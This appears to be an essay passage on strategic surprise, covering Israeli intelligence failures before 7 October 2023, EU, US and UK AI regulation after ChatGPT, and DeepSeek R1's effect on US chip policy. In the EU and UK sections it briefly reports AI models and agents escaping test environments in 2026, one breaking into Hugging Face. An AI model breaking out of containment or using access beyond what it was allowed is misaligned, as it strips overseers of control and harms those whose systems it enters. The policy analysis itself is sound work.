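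The sergeant's evidence was unusually good. Hamas trained all the time, so an exercise by itself meant little, but one that matched a captured plan for a mass invasion was much more likely if Hamas meant to carry out the plan.

Officers also trusted the border fence, which Israel had completed in 2021 for about a billion dollars, with cameras, radar, remote-controlled guns and an underground wall against tunnels. They believed it would neutralise any threat from across the border, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army report reveals years of misreading Hamas*, and the army later faulted its own "excessive reliance on early warnings" in planning the defence. The fence was supposed to detect and delay an attack, but Hamas used drones to disable cameras and guns, so many commanders lost their view of the border as attackers were crossing it.

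The last warning began on the evening of 5 October, when Hamas started gradually activating 45 SIM cards in Gaza, according to the Shin Bet's own inquiry as reported by Michigan Public (2025). Agents discounted this because Hamas had activated a similar number at the same time the year before. At 3:03 on the morning of 7 October, the Shin Bet told the other security services that the activity, with other signs, could point to an offensive, and it later sent a small team south. Hamas attacked at about 6:30.

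Checking the SIM cards against the previous year was sensible but may have been misleading. The army has since learned that Hamas had come close to attacking three times before. Captured minutes of Hamas meetings indicate that it first planned the attack for the autumn of 2022. The earlier activation, which looked like harmless routine, may therefore have been preparation for a real attack that Hamas postponed. Israeli officials may have made the same mistake about Egypt's plans for May 1973.

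The officers on duty also did not need to be sure an attack was coming. Rousing the troops along the border would have been such a small burden, compared with the harm it could prevent, that even a small chance of attack justified it. Some worried that visible movements would reveal how they were getting their intelligence. That was a real drawback, but far too small to change the conclusion.

### Why the reforms did not help

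One common explanation is that the reforms decayed. A former deputy foreign minister argues in The Jerusalem Post that the devil's advocate office stayed small while Unit 8200 grew enormously. The office's staff had to rely mostly on finished summaries already shaped by the analysts' assumptions, and its head depended for promotion on the general whose organisation the office criticised. Aman also remained dominant in intelligence assessment. A 2025 Hoover Institution brief describes it as the leading national estimator, with the largest analysis staff, while the Mossad and Shin Bet concentrate on operations.

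This is partly right, but the dissent that the reformers wanted did exist in 2023. The office did give warnings, if the news reports are correct. The Mossad had judged that Hamas was not deterred, according to a Hebrew investigation for Ynet whose title translates as *The document Netanyahu published is full of lies and distortions* (Bergman and Rubovich, 2026). The document is a 55-page account, released in February 2026, in which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu says that his security chiefs misled him. The investigation also reports that officials did pass him the "Jericho Wall" plan. If so, some of the failure lies with the leaders who received warnings, which is where Betts would have looked for it.

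Another explanation is that people discount dissent when they know someone is paid to produce it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested this in experiments published in 2001. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers had small groups work on a problem with one dissenting member. In some groups the dissenter sincerely held the view. In others the experimenters openly assigned the role, and the other members knew that the dissenter privately agreed with the assigned view, knew that the dissenter disagreed with it, or did not know the dissenter's view. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the devil's advocates. In a related experiment by Nemeth's team, people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

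Another reason to discount the office's objections is that they may be weak evidence of error. Suppose 5% of Aman's main assessments are badly wrong. If the office had to oppose every assessment, its objections would carry no information. If it opposed 60% of the wrong ones and 30% of the sound ones, an objection would raise the chance of serious error from 5% to nearly 10%. A busy minister could easily ignore that increase, although it would still justify a minor precaution.

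The experiments used groups of strangers in short sessions, whereas Israeli officers had worked with the office for years. Other laboratory research has found that a devil's advocate is still better than no challenge at all. The theory also does not explain the most important cases. The lieutenant in 1973 and the sergeant in 2023 were sincere, and their superiors dismissed them too. Their low rank and their superiors' confidence probably mattered more than whether anyone had assigned them to disagree.

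The third possibility is that no reform can abolish surprise. Hamas worked hard to deceive Israel, and a determined enemy will sometimes succeed. That applies to warning, but Israel's losses also depended on how few soldiers were stationed behind the fence. The Agranat Commission had criticised an army that could not cope without warning, and fifty years later the army's own investigators made nearly the same criticism. The best-remembered reforms of 1974 concerned who assesses the enemy. Israel also built a much larger army in the 1970s, when military spending approached 30% of national output, but it could not afford this for long, and by 2022 the share had fallen below 5%. Forces kept in case a warning fails look wasteful in every year without an attack, so they are an obvious thing to cut.

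### What Israel has changed since

Lieutenant General Eyal Zamir, who became chief of staff in March 2025, appointed a committee of reserve officers under Sami Turgeman to check the army's inquiries. It rated only 10 of the 25 as good, according to The Jewish Chronicle. Zamir received the committee's findings that November. Israel National News reports that the committee found the army had enough high-quality information to raise an alert, and that nobody had properly investigated the army's handling of the "Jericho Wall" plan. Later that month Zamir dismissed several senior officers (Connor, 2025, *Israel fires senior officers over October 7 'failure'*) and appointed the retired general Roni Numa to investigate "Jericho Wall".

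Some of the new measures closely resemble those of 1974. Officers have lost their posts, Aman has strengthened the devil's advocate office, and early warning is again its top priority. Numa, whose inquiry was still under way in July 2026, has said he was shocked to find that serious people in the units had thought speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and the culture. An extra critic would not solve that problem. Better-trained listeners could improve discrimination between real threats and false alarms, but it will take years to find out whether they do.

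Zamir has also made surprise war the guiding principle for the army's readiness. This addresses the criticism that reformers neglected after 1974, since an army that expects to be surprised depends less on forecasts. But the army has published no trigger for action, such as a rule that it must reinforce a border when it sees an enemy rehearsing a plan the army has captured. Instructions without a trigger can easily lapse, as the July 2022 order to prepare for "Jericho Wall" did.

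The larger change is in how much risk Israel will tolerate. It has kept troops inside Gaza, Lebanon and Syria to hold enemies away from its border, and in June 2025 it attacked Iran to stop a nuclear threat from growing. As with American strategy after 2001, this is mostly a change in the threshold for using force. These actions have killed many people, cost a great deal of money and seriously weakened foreign support for Israel.

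No state commission has yet examined the political leadership. Israel's Supreme Court president appoints the members of a state commission, but Netanyahu wanted politicians to choose them. In July 2026 his coalition advanced a bill for a six-member committee (Ettinger, 2026, *Oct. 7 political inquiry bill passes first reading as opposition boycotts*). On 25 November, after the October election, the new parliament voted 65 to 50 to give preliminary approval to a rival bill for a state commission. The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026) adds that the commission would have five members and a year to publish an interim report, and that the bill needed three more rounds of voting.

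By 4 December Netanyahu was offering a state inquiry himself, according to i24NEWS's *Eisenkot aims to form government next week as Netanyahu offers state inquiry* (2026). Gadi Eisenkot, the former general who has promised one, has since told the president that he has formed a government, which parliament must still approve. Eisenkot was chief of staff from 2015 to 2019, so a commission that goes back to 2016, when Hamas's planning began, would have to examine his decisions too.

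## ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022–2023: three responses, in the European Union, the United States and Britain

Egypt in 1973 and Hamas in 2023 worked hard to hide their plans, but the American company OpenAI had hidden very little before it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In May 2020 it had published a paper on GPT-3, a *large language model* (a program that learns to produce text by predicting the next word in an enormous body of writing), and it had sold access to the model since then. ChatGPT ran on an improved version and added a free chat window, which by one estimate drew 100 million users within two months. When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the surprise was the model's ability. OpenAI reported that it scored in about the top tenth of candidates on a simulated American bar exam, where its predecessor had scored in the bottom tenth. A later reanalysis lowered GPT-4's ranking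 but still put it above the typical candidate.

Few people had written down what they expected, but in August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, had asked professional forecasters to predict how AI models would score on several tests. They expected the best model to solve about 13% of a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, and it solved 50%. On a broad multiple-choice exam they expected 57%, and the best model scored 68%. So there was evidence before ChatGPT that forecasters were underestimating AI progress, but they continued to do so. In a tournament held between June and October 2022, forecasters with strong records gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI models reached it in July 2025.

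### The European Union: a law already half written

The European Commission's draft AI Act, proposed in April 2021, sorted AI by purpose. It banned a few uses, put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring and welfare decisions, and required little of chatbots beyond telling people they were talking to a machine. A model that can write a poem, a program or a job rejection has no single purpose, so it fitted none of these categories. The Berkman Klein Center (2023), a research centre at Harvard, called this a significant hole in the draft.

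European officials noticed before the public did that the proposed AI law did not address general-purpose systems. Slovenia, which chaired the member states' negotiations in late 2021, added them to a compromise text that November. According to the Associated Press story *In global rush to regulate AI, Europe set to be trailblazer*, published in Macau Daily Times, lawmakers had considered covering such systems but were unsure how to do it or whether they needed to. "Then ChatGPT kind of boom, exploded," said Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members of the European Parliament leading work on the law. The member states had finished a draft of their common position on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release.

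| Text | Date | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | April 2021 | None aimed at them |
| Member states' position | December 2022 | Many of the high-risk duties if the system might end up in a high-risk use, with the Commission to settle the details later |
| Parliament's position | June 2023 | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks, test and document the model, and summarise the copyrighted material used to train it |
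| Final law | Agreed December 2023 | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data, with lighter duties for open models; testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports for models with "systemic risk" |

Politico ran the headline *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI*, and Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, also describe legislators as surprised. Both describe the politics fairly, but MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* pointed out that governments had already been debating such systems, and warned that politicians might rewrite the law after every heavily hyped advance. ChatGPT seems mainly to have added urgency. According to Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*, that urgency shaped Parliament's separate tier of rules for foundation models, the term then used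 for models that others can adapt to many uses.

The rules were nearly dropped again in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy, two of which had promising AI start-ups, proposed replacing binding duties on such models with codes of conduct. The negotiators kept the duties but applied the strictest only to the most capable models, so they needed a way to identify those models.

### Counting operations

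The Act places a model in the upper tier if it has *high-impact capabilities*, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. There was no agreed test for this, so the negotiators added a presumption that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performed perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in real training, so 10,000 of them would have needed about a month to reach that threshold.

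Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is useful as a warning sign because a company knows roughly how much it will use before it starts, whereas even the developers do not know what a model can do until they have tested it. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of knowing that it will, and can then argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also move a model below the threshold into the upper tier, for instance because many European businesses use it. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to models that worry them, which allows it to investigate but does not oblige it to.

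The threshold of 10²⁵ operations was a rough guess at a boundary that kept moving. When negotiators settled on it, the Commission thought it covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. By the middle of 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than thirty models above it. Meanwhile, by Epoch's 2024 estimate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model as good as one that took 10²⁵ operations to train in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ in 2026. Over time, a fixed threshold therefore captures more models that are well behind the best and misses more good models trained with less compute. One example of the latter is the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which on public estimates took less than half the compute needed to trigger the presumption.

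Legislators anticipated some of this and told the Commission to amend the number when better algorithms or hardware made that necessary. Parliament or the member states can block an amendment. Raising the number to 10²⁶ would be a plain threshold shift, with fewer false alarms and more misses. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators, which could improve discrimination. Defenders of compute thresholds, such as Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, recommended them in 2024 as a first filter for deciding which models regulators should examine more closely. That seems right, but someone then has to examine those models.

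The detailed duties are in a code of practice, which independent experts drafted in consultation with about a thousand participants. The Commission published it in July 2025, two months late. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies. Most leading developers signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A developer of a model in the upper tier that follows the code must consider four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It must also set its own triggers in advance, by defining the levels of risk it would not accept and what it will do as a model approaches them.

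### Enforcement in 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order companies to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

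In July, just before the Commission gained its powers under the Act, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Gao (2026), in *EU AI regulation enters the "substantive enforcement" stage*, an article in Chinese for the business news service Yicai, quotes Brando Benifei, who had led the law through Parliament with Tudorache, complaining that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. The upper tier's duty to report serious incidents had been in force for almost a year, but the Act exempts research and testing on a model that is not yet on the market, so a break-in during testing could fall outside that duty. The new powers gave the Commission the right to question developers, and by November it was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic, a rival American developer, about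 safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

The shortage of people may matter more than the gaps in the text. A few days before the powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. They must check the work of companies that spend billions of dollars a year on research. The AI Office does at least keep a running review of new capabilities, incidents and the use of AI in AI research, which it presented to its advisory forum in November, as Uuk reports.

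The EU has postponed much of the rest of the law. In 2026 it delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk uses, the core of the 2021 proposal, until December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. Gao adds that by March only eight member states had told the Commission whom to contact about market supervision, a step due in August 2025. So the rules that officials added after a surprise are in force before those they had planned from the beginning. This order may owe as much to luck as to judgment, since the general-purpose rules apply to a few dozen companies that one office in Brussels can supervise, while the high-risk rules need technical standards and regulators in 27 countries.

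### The United States: an order that lasted less than fifteen months

President Biden first asked companies for promises, and in July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed at the White House to test models before release and share information about risks. He signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, two days before an international summit in Britain. The timing annoyed some Europeans. Haber (2024) wrote in *I advised the EU on its landmark AI Act* that the Americans and the British had pre-empted a law Brussels had been working on for years.

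The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president demand information from industry. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. They also had to report who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical speed of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, fast enough to do 10²⁶ in under twelve days, also had to report them.

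Biden's officials treated these figures as temporary, and told the Commerce secretary to set proper ones and keep revising them. They also counted a model as dangerous if someone could easily modify it to cause harm, even if its developer had added safeguards. But the order triggered only reporting. It did not require a company to delay a model, or an official to act, because of a bad test result.

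The reporting requirement was a modest and, in principle, good way to deal with uncertainty, since it was designed to produce knowledge that officials lacked. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finished the rule. By public estimates, no model on the market had clearly passed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations when Donald Trump returned to office, although several companies were training or planning models that would. The 2024 Republican platform had called Biden's order dangerous and promised to repeal it, saying it hindered innovation, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Because the reports were confidential, outsiders cannot judge what the government learned from them.

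The AI Safety Institute, which could test new models, outlasted Biden's order. The Commerce Department had set it up within NIST, its standards agency, in the days after he signed. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release, and that autumn it ran joint tests with its British counterpart. The new administration kept the institute, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and narrowed its focus towards national security and foreign competition. Congress had not written the compulsory reports or the voluntary testing into law. The reports ended in a day, but the testing continued because the companies had agreed to it separately and the new president saw a use for it.

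The threshold of 10²⁶ operations also survived in California law. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made developers of models above that threshold take precautions against catastrophic harm. He argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He asked a group of academics for advice, without committing himself to a date or an outcome. They published it in June 2025, and that September he signed a different law with the same threshold. It mostly requires developers to publish information and report serious incidents, instead of holding them to a general duty of care.

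### Britain: law once "understanding of risk has matured"

The British government published its white paper on AI, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, on 29 March 2023, two weeks after the release of GPT-4. The government proposed no new law or regulator. It asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines and financial services, to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, within their own fields. General-purpose models are hard to fit into this scheme because no single regulator is responsible for them, which is also why they did not fit the European draft.

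Within months Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was taking the most capable models much more seriously. His government set up a £100 million taskforce to study them, and in November 2023 he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration about the risks, and leading companies promised to let governments test new models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

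In February 2024, ministers explained their position on legislation in a second paper with the same main title, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). They expected that every country would eventually need binding rules for the most capable models, "once understanding of risk has matured". They thought rules made too early might miss the real risks, go out of date quickly or stifle innovation, so Britain would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do". They admitted that competition between companies might undermine voluntary promises, which would also be harder to police as more companies built such models.

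Waiting can be sensible if an institution knows what it will learn, by when, and what it will then do. The paper did reasonably well on the first. It described the government's first challenge as not knowing what the most powerful systems could do, and gave AISI the job of finding out. Few governments fund an institute to inform a decision they have postponed. The paper said AISI's tests would give early warning of some of the gravest risks. It also listed questions for the government to answer, such as which risks to regulate and whether to set a threshold using both compute and capability tests.

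But the paper set no date for deciding whether the risks were now understood well enough, though ministers promised further papers and set deadlines for several smaller tasks. They were also vague about what would follow, committing only to consider binding measures if existing safeguards had become inadequate, they had found a targeted remedy, they doubted that all companies would carry out voluntary measures, existing legal powers were not enough, and they were confident that a law would reduce risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition. If all five conditions were true and officials had an independent 80% chance of recognising each one, they would recognise all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice such judgments are linked, so the true figure would be higher, but the test is still demanding.

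### What Britain learned, and what it did

AISI did learn a good deal. It now has more than a hundred technical staff, and several other governments' institutes use Inspect, its free software for testing models. In September 2026 the minister for AI reported one of its findings to Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). The length of the cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and the newest models were well ahead of that trend. Doubling every five months makes the tasks about twelve times as long in eighteen months.

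Legislation did not keep up with the evidence. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised to seek appropriate legislation on the most powerful models, but it had published no bill by the end of 2025. In a debate that December, a minister was still talking about balancing growth and safety and remaining adaptable (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He promoted an "AI growth lab", where businesses could try out products under relaxed rules. The following October, Breese (2026) found in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was still struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

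Ministers became more worried during 2026. Over the summer, AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, got out of test environments at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself. In September Narayan told Parliament that standard security measures would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. In October he promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". On the same day the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would look at ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, through a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament.

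On 29 November AISI's directors wrote to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, who read parts of their letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. The letter is public as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. They also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the national cybersecurity agency in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the committee transcript published in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

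In 2024 ministers had treated uncertainty about AI as a reason to wait, but Burnham treated it as a reason to act urgently, mainly through international agreement. He wants the G20, the group of major economies Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four principles: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also announced that the latest budget contained another £500 million for testing models and cyber defence. Two days later Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that international agreement would come before any dedicated British law.

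Ministers now have a different reason for waiting. On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said that a British AI law could deprive the country of access to the newest models and was not something any one country could pass (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). This argument does not depend on how well AI is understood, so more research by AISI would not answer it.

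Reynolds has a point about AISI's dependence on the companies. It has no legal power to see a model before release, so it relies on their goodwill. In September the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI got its access back after 17 days. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) concludes that the institute can no longer take early access for granted and should develop other kinds of work. The episode also bears on the case for waiting, because waiting makes sense only if the institution keeps learning, and another government had just shown that it could interrupt that learning with a request.

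Narayan compared the present with 1833, when Britain created an inspectorate for its textile mills because earlier factory laws had achieved little without people to enforce them. Parliament appointed only four inspectors for thousands of mills. AISI has many more experts, but the inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills, and AISI has no comparable right. The European Commission does, along with a unit of 36 people. British ministers may be moving towards such a power without calling it an AI law. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the government proposed a new clause for the cybersecurity bill in October that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. If Smith's reading is right, the clause would expose Britain to much the same risk of losing access that Reynolds described.

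### How much evidence should come before rules?

The British position of 2024 was part of a wider dispute about when to act on limited evidence. Governments at Bletchley had commissioned a scientific review of AI risks, and the first full *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appeared in January 2025. It described an "evidence dilemma" in which measures based on limited evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but if policymakers wait for strong evidence, a danger may arrive too quickly for anyone to prepare. To ease the dilemma, it suggested early warning systems tied to specific precautions and a requirement that developers show their models are safe before release.

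The following month Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argued that calls for strong evidence are not neutral. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s had asked for more research to put off regulation. In their view, the evidence about AI is also skewed, because companies choose what to disclose and because familiar, easily measured harms get more study than unprecedented ones. A government that waits for a high standard of proof will therefore tend to neglect the dangers that are hardest to study. They proposed fifteen policies intended mainly to produce evidence, including registering models, reporting incidents, assessing risks independently and protecting whistleblowers.

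The historical comparison is weaker than the rest of the argument. By the mid-1960s researchers had strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, and the tobacco companies were denying it. Many of the worst dangers of AI have not happened, and people with no financial interest can doubt them. The point about who holds the evidence is much stronger. In Burnham's committee hearing, the MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A government can hardly ask for better evidence before it acts if the companies decide how much of it to release.

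Even people who think serious danger is unlikely have reason to support rules that collect evidence. In the earlier example, with a 20% chance of real danger, the average loss from waiting was 2 + 18q, where q was the chance that the harm would come before people knew whether the danger was real. Suppose a reporting rule adds a loss of 1 but helps people find out sooner. It is worthwhile if it reduces q by more than 1/18, or about 6 percentage points. A rule that restricts products is much more burdensome, so it needs a much stronger justification.

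Opponents of early rules reply that legislators who do not understand a technology will regulate the wrong thing, and that the mistake will last. Their best examples come from the European law. Its drafters concentrated in 2021 on the purposes of AI systems, but ChatGPT, the most important system a year and a half later, had no particular purpose. In 2023 they added a threshold for training compute that cheaper training was already making obsolete. OpenAI's o1 model weakened the threshold further in September 2024, because it improved its answers by spending longer on each question, and the operations it performs while answering do not count as training. Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, had warned that summer that compute was a poor guide to risk. The objection also applies to reporting rules, because someone still has to choose who must report, and a badly chosen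 threshold can leave officials wrongly confident that they are watching the right companies.

Researchers on both sides agree on more than their dispute suggests. Rishi Bommasani and nineteen colleagues argued in *Science* in 2025 that AI policy should rest on evidence and that governments should use policy to produce that evidence faster. They favoured testing before release, monitoring afterwards and legal protection for outside researchers, much of which Casper and colleagues also list. The position paper *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that the largest machine learning conference help researchers work out what they agree on, since nobody currently has that job.

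They still disagree about rules that restrict companies, and the answer depends on how easily a government can correct a mistake. The European experience supports both sides. The 2021 draft did not cover general-purpose models, but because a draft existed, the European Parliament could add them within seven months of ChatGPT's release. Britain had no bill to amend and still has no dedicated AI law. The EU's ability to amend its rules also let it postpone those for high-risk systems by more than a year when industry and governments said they were not ready.

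## DeepSeek R1, January 2025: a rival's model and US technology policy

In 2023 European and American officials decided that they would most closely watch the AI models that took the most computing to train. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1, a model that rivalled some of the best American ones but took much less computing to train. DeepSeek also published the weights, so anyone could download, run and adapt the model. On the same day Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order, which had set the American computing threshold for closer oversight.

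### The six-million-dollar figure

R1 is a *reasoning model*, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. DeepSeek made it from an earlier model, V3, by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that an early version attempted each question 16 times, and that training reinforced the attempts that scored above the average for that question. The early version's success rate on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American high school students, rose from 16% to 78%. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. It was behind o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and further behind on one test of editing code.

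Most of the excitement was about R1's cost, which reporters put at about $6 million, but that figure came from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published the month before, and was for V3. DeepSeek had multiplied 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. It said this excluded earlier research and experiments, and the figure also left out salaries and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek later put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, calculated in the same way.

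So the figure was only an estimate of what the final training run would cost someone who rented the chips and already knew what to do. It gives little indication of what a Chinese company needs to get to that point. CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* reports that the hedge fund, High-Flyer, had invested at least $420 million in DeepSeek and given it access to a computer with 10,000 older Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, thought DeepSeek could probably use about 60,000 chips.

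On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting the company's value by almost $600 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Investors feared that cheaper training would reduce chip sales, but AI companies kept buying more chips, and Nvidia's shares passed their old peak that summer. Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry, and the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment.

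### What specialists already knew

Andreessen's comparison with Sputnik fits in a way he may not have intended, because specialists had expected both. In May 2024 DeepSeek released V2 at prices so low that they set off a price war among Chinese AI companies. V2 already had the two main design features that made V3 cheap. One of them, *mixture of experts*, uses only part of the network for each word. V3 activates 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) at a time.

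DeepSeek showed a preview of R1 in November 2024 and released V3, with the cost figure, on 26 December. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, commented on the small budget the same day. According to the V3 report, DeepSeek had used a model from the R1 series to help train V3. A reader of these papers would have expected something like R1 within months, but most investors and politicians apparently had not read them.

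Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in a January 2025 essay that DeepSeek's V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older, and that its cost was roughly in line with the usual fall in training costs. He runs a competitor and wanted tighter export controls, so he had reasons to play DeepSeek down, but his estimate has held up. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026), an analyst at the America First Policy Institute, cited Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models had been seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023.

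### Which documents came from the shock

American AI policy changed a great deal in 2025, but the timing of the changes suggests that R1 did not cause all of them.

| Document or decision | Date | Already under way before R1? | Who had to watch what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide chip export rule | Issued 13 January 2025; withdrawal announced 13 May | Yes; issued a week before | Commerce Department: chip exports by country, and the best open models |
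| Executive order on AI leadership | 23 January | Yes; a campaign promise | Nobody |
| Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip | 9 April, reversed in July | Partly; Biden's officials had discussed it | Licensing officials: individual sales |
| House select committee's report | 16 April | No | Nobody; it made recommendations |
| AI Action Plan | 23 July | Yes; ordered on 23 January | CAISI: American and foreign models; Commerce: diverted chips |

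Trump signed the order on AI leadership three days after R1's release and four days before the market fell, but it had little to do with DeepSeek. He declared a policy of sustaining American "dominance" in AI, gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan, and told them to find and undo what agencies had done under Biden's order. The order contains nothing about uncertainty over what AI might do or how fast rivals were progressing.

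The chip rule was the last large piece of Biden's AI policy. It gave 18 allies nearly unrestricted access to advanced chips, kept the existing ban on China, and capped sales to most other countries. It also restricted exports of the weights of the largest closed models, but exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since controlling it would achieve nothing. This was sensible given the uncertainty, because the limit would have risen as open models improved. Trump's officials announced the rule's withdrawal two days before companies had to comply. They said it was burdensome and treated dozens of friendly countries as second-class. They did not say that R1 had changed their minds, and Nvidia and several of the capped countries had opposed the rule from the start.

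R1 probably mattered most to the decision to restrict the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the 2023 export limits. The chip was poor for training large models but good for running them, and reasoning models take a lot of computing power to run because they write so much before they answer. At the end of January, the leaders of the House select committee on China cited DeepSeek when they asked the White House to consider restricting the chip. In April, the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion, according to NYU's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying*.

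The restriction lasted three months. In July the government said it would grant licences, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the change to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip, for a 25% share. Officials explained these decisions mainly in terms of trade and market share, and had not said beforehand what evidence about Chinese AI would make them tighten or loosen the limits. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued another rule to close a loophole. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

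### "Strategic surprise"

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) published the only major document that was plainly a response to R1. An unnamed American AI executive told the committee that some in the industry put the American lead at 18 months, but that it was "closer to three months". The committee recommended tighter export controls and, separately, that the government "prevent and prepare for strategic surprise related to advanced AI". According to the law firm Mintz (2025), the second recommendation meant preparing for rivals to use advanced AI and having the Commerce Department closely monitor Chinese progress toward highly advanced systems. CyberScoop adds that the committee wanted officials to track companies like DeepSeek at an earlier stage. The committee was asking for better anticipation as well as raising alarm, but it could not require anyone to carry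 out its recommendations.

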